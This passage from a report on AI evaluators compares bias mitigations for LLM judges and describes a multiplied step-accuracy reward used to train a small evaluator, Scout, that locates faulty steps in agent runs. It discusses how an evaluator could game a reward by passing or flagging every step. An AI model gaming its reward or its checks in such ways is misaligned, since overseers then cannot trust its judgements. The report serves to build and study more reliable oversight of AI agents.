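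Soumik ran the broadest of these trials, with nine mitigations and five judges. It tested for preferences for a certain style, length, position or model family, not for confirmation bias. Its most useful lesson for guess-first evaluators is that the same mitigation can help on one set of answers and do harm on another.

One mitigation shows the judge two answers in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree. Another makes the judge reason step by step before deciding. A third combines the two and adds a five-part rubric. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human labels, first on MT-Bench, where 24 per cent of the labels are ties, and then on LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better.

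| Judge | No mitigation | Both orders | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

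The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench but cut Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. Judging in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because a tie is always wrong there. Some of the gains on MT-Bench may have come simply from judges calling more ties, since 97 of the 400 labels there were ties. Llama went from 14 ties to 80 with the combined method.

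Calling a tie when two readings disagree leaves the disagreement unresolved. A guess-first evaluator would do the same if it marked every dispute between its two passes as uncertain. Sending those disputes to a separate check would take more work, but it wouldn't discard the correct reading.

Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice, although Claude was the only judge it clearly helped on both benchmarks. It also reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for answers with headings and bullet points, but gave GPT-4o a new preference for longer answers. All five judges are now old, so these results are more useful as evidence that mitigations need testing on each task than as a guide to choosing one.

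### Rewarding accuracy on sound and faulty steps

Leading models differ widely in the errors they make. On the software-engineering runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of the failures but also flagged about 55 per cent of the sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17 per cent of the sound runs but missed 68 per cent of the failures. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision and the number of runs of each kind. Neither model started from a guess about the failure, but a remedy that helped one could make the other worse.

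The same researchers trained Scout, a small evaluator with 4 billion parameters, using the reward that multiplies accuracy on the correct steps of a failed run (R_c) by accuracy on the incorrect steps (R_i).

Multiplying R_c and R_i matters because most steps are correct. Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and three faulty ones. An evaluator that passes every step has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, which average to 0.5. One that catches a single fault and wrongly flags three correct steps would average only 0.61. Multiplying gives them 0 and 0.30, a clear advantage for the evaluator that found a fault. Rewarding only a perfect set of labels would also rule out lazy strategies, but on a long run the evaluator would almost never be rewarded and would have little to learn from.

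Marking every step as faulty also makes the product zero, but on a failed run it still earns the 0.3 for a correct overall verdict. The researchers added this part of the reward so the evaluator could learn something before it could locate any faults. On a sound run, marking every step as faulty earns nothing, while passing every step earns the full reward of 1.

In the 30-step run, one false alarm lowers R_c from 1 to 0.96, whereas one missed fault lowers R_i from 1 to 0.67. An evaluator that already knew a run had failed would therefore lose little by reporting a doubtful guess, but on a sound run a single false alarm would lose it the whole reward. If a developer used this reward to train a guess-first evaluator, most of the pressure against over-confirmation would come from sound runs, so the training data would need plenty of them, including some that looked suspicious.

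Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models did. It also chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The attempts it chose succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the figures were 78.0 and 75.8 per cent. These results don't show how much the multiplied reward contributed, because Scout also learned from about 1,900 runs with every step labelled, and the researchers report no comparison with a version trained on a different reward.

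The written examples in that earlier stage could even have encouraged confirmation bias. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them after seeing the correct labels for which steps were faulty, so it had little need to raise a suspicion, check it and withdraw it. For a guess-first evaluator, developers could add some examples that reject a plausible but wrong first guess and others in which the guess turns out to be right.
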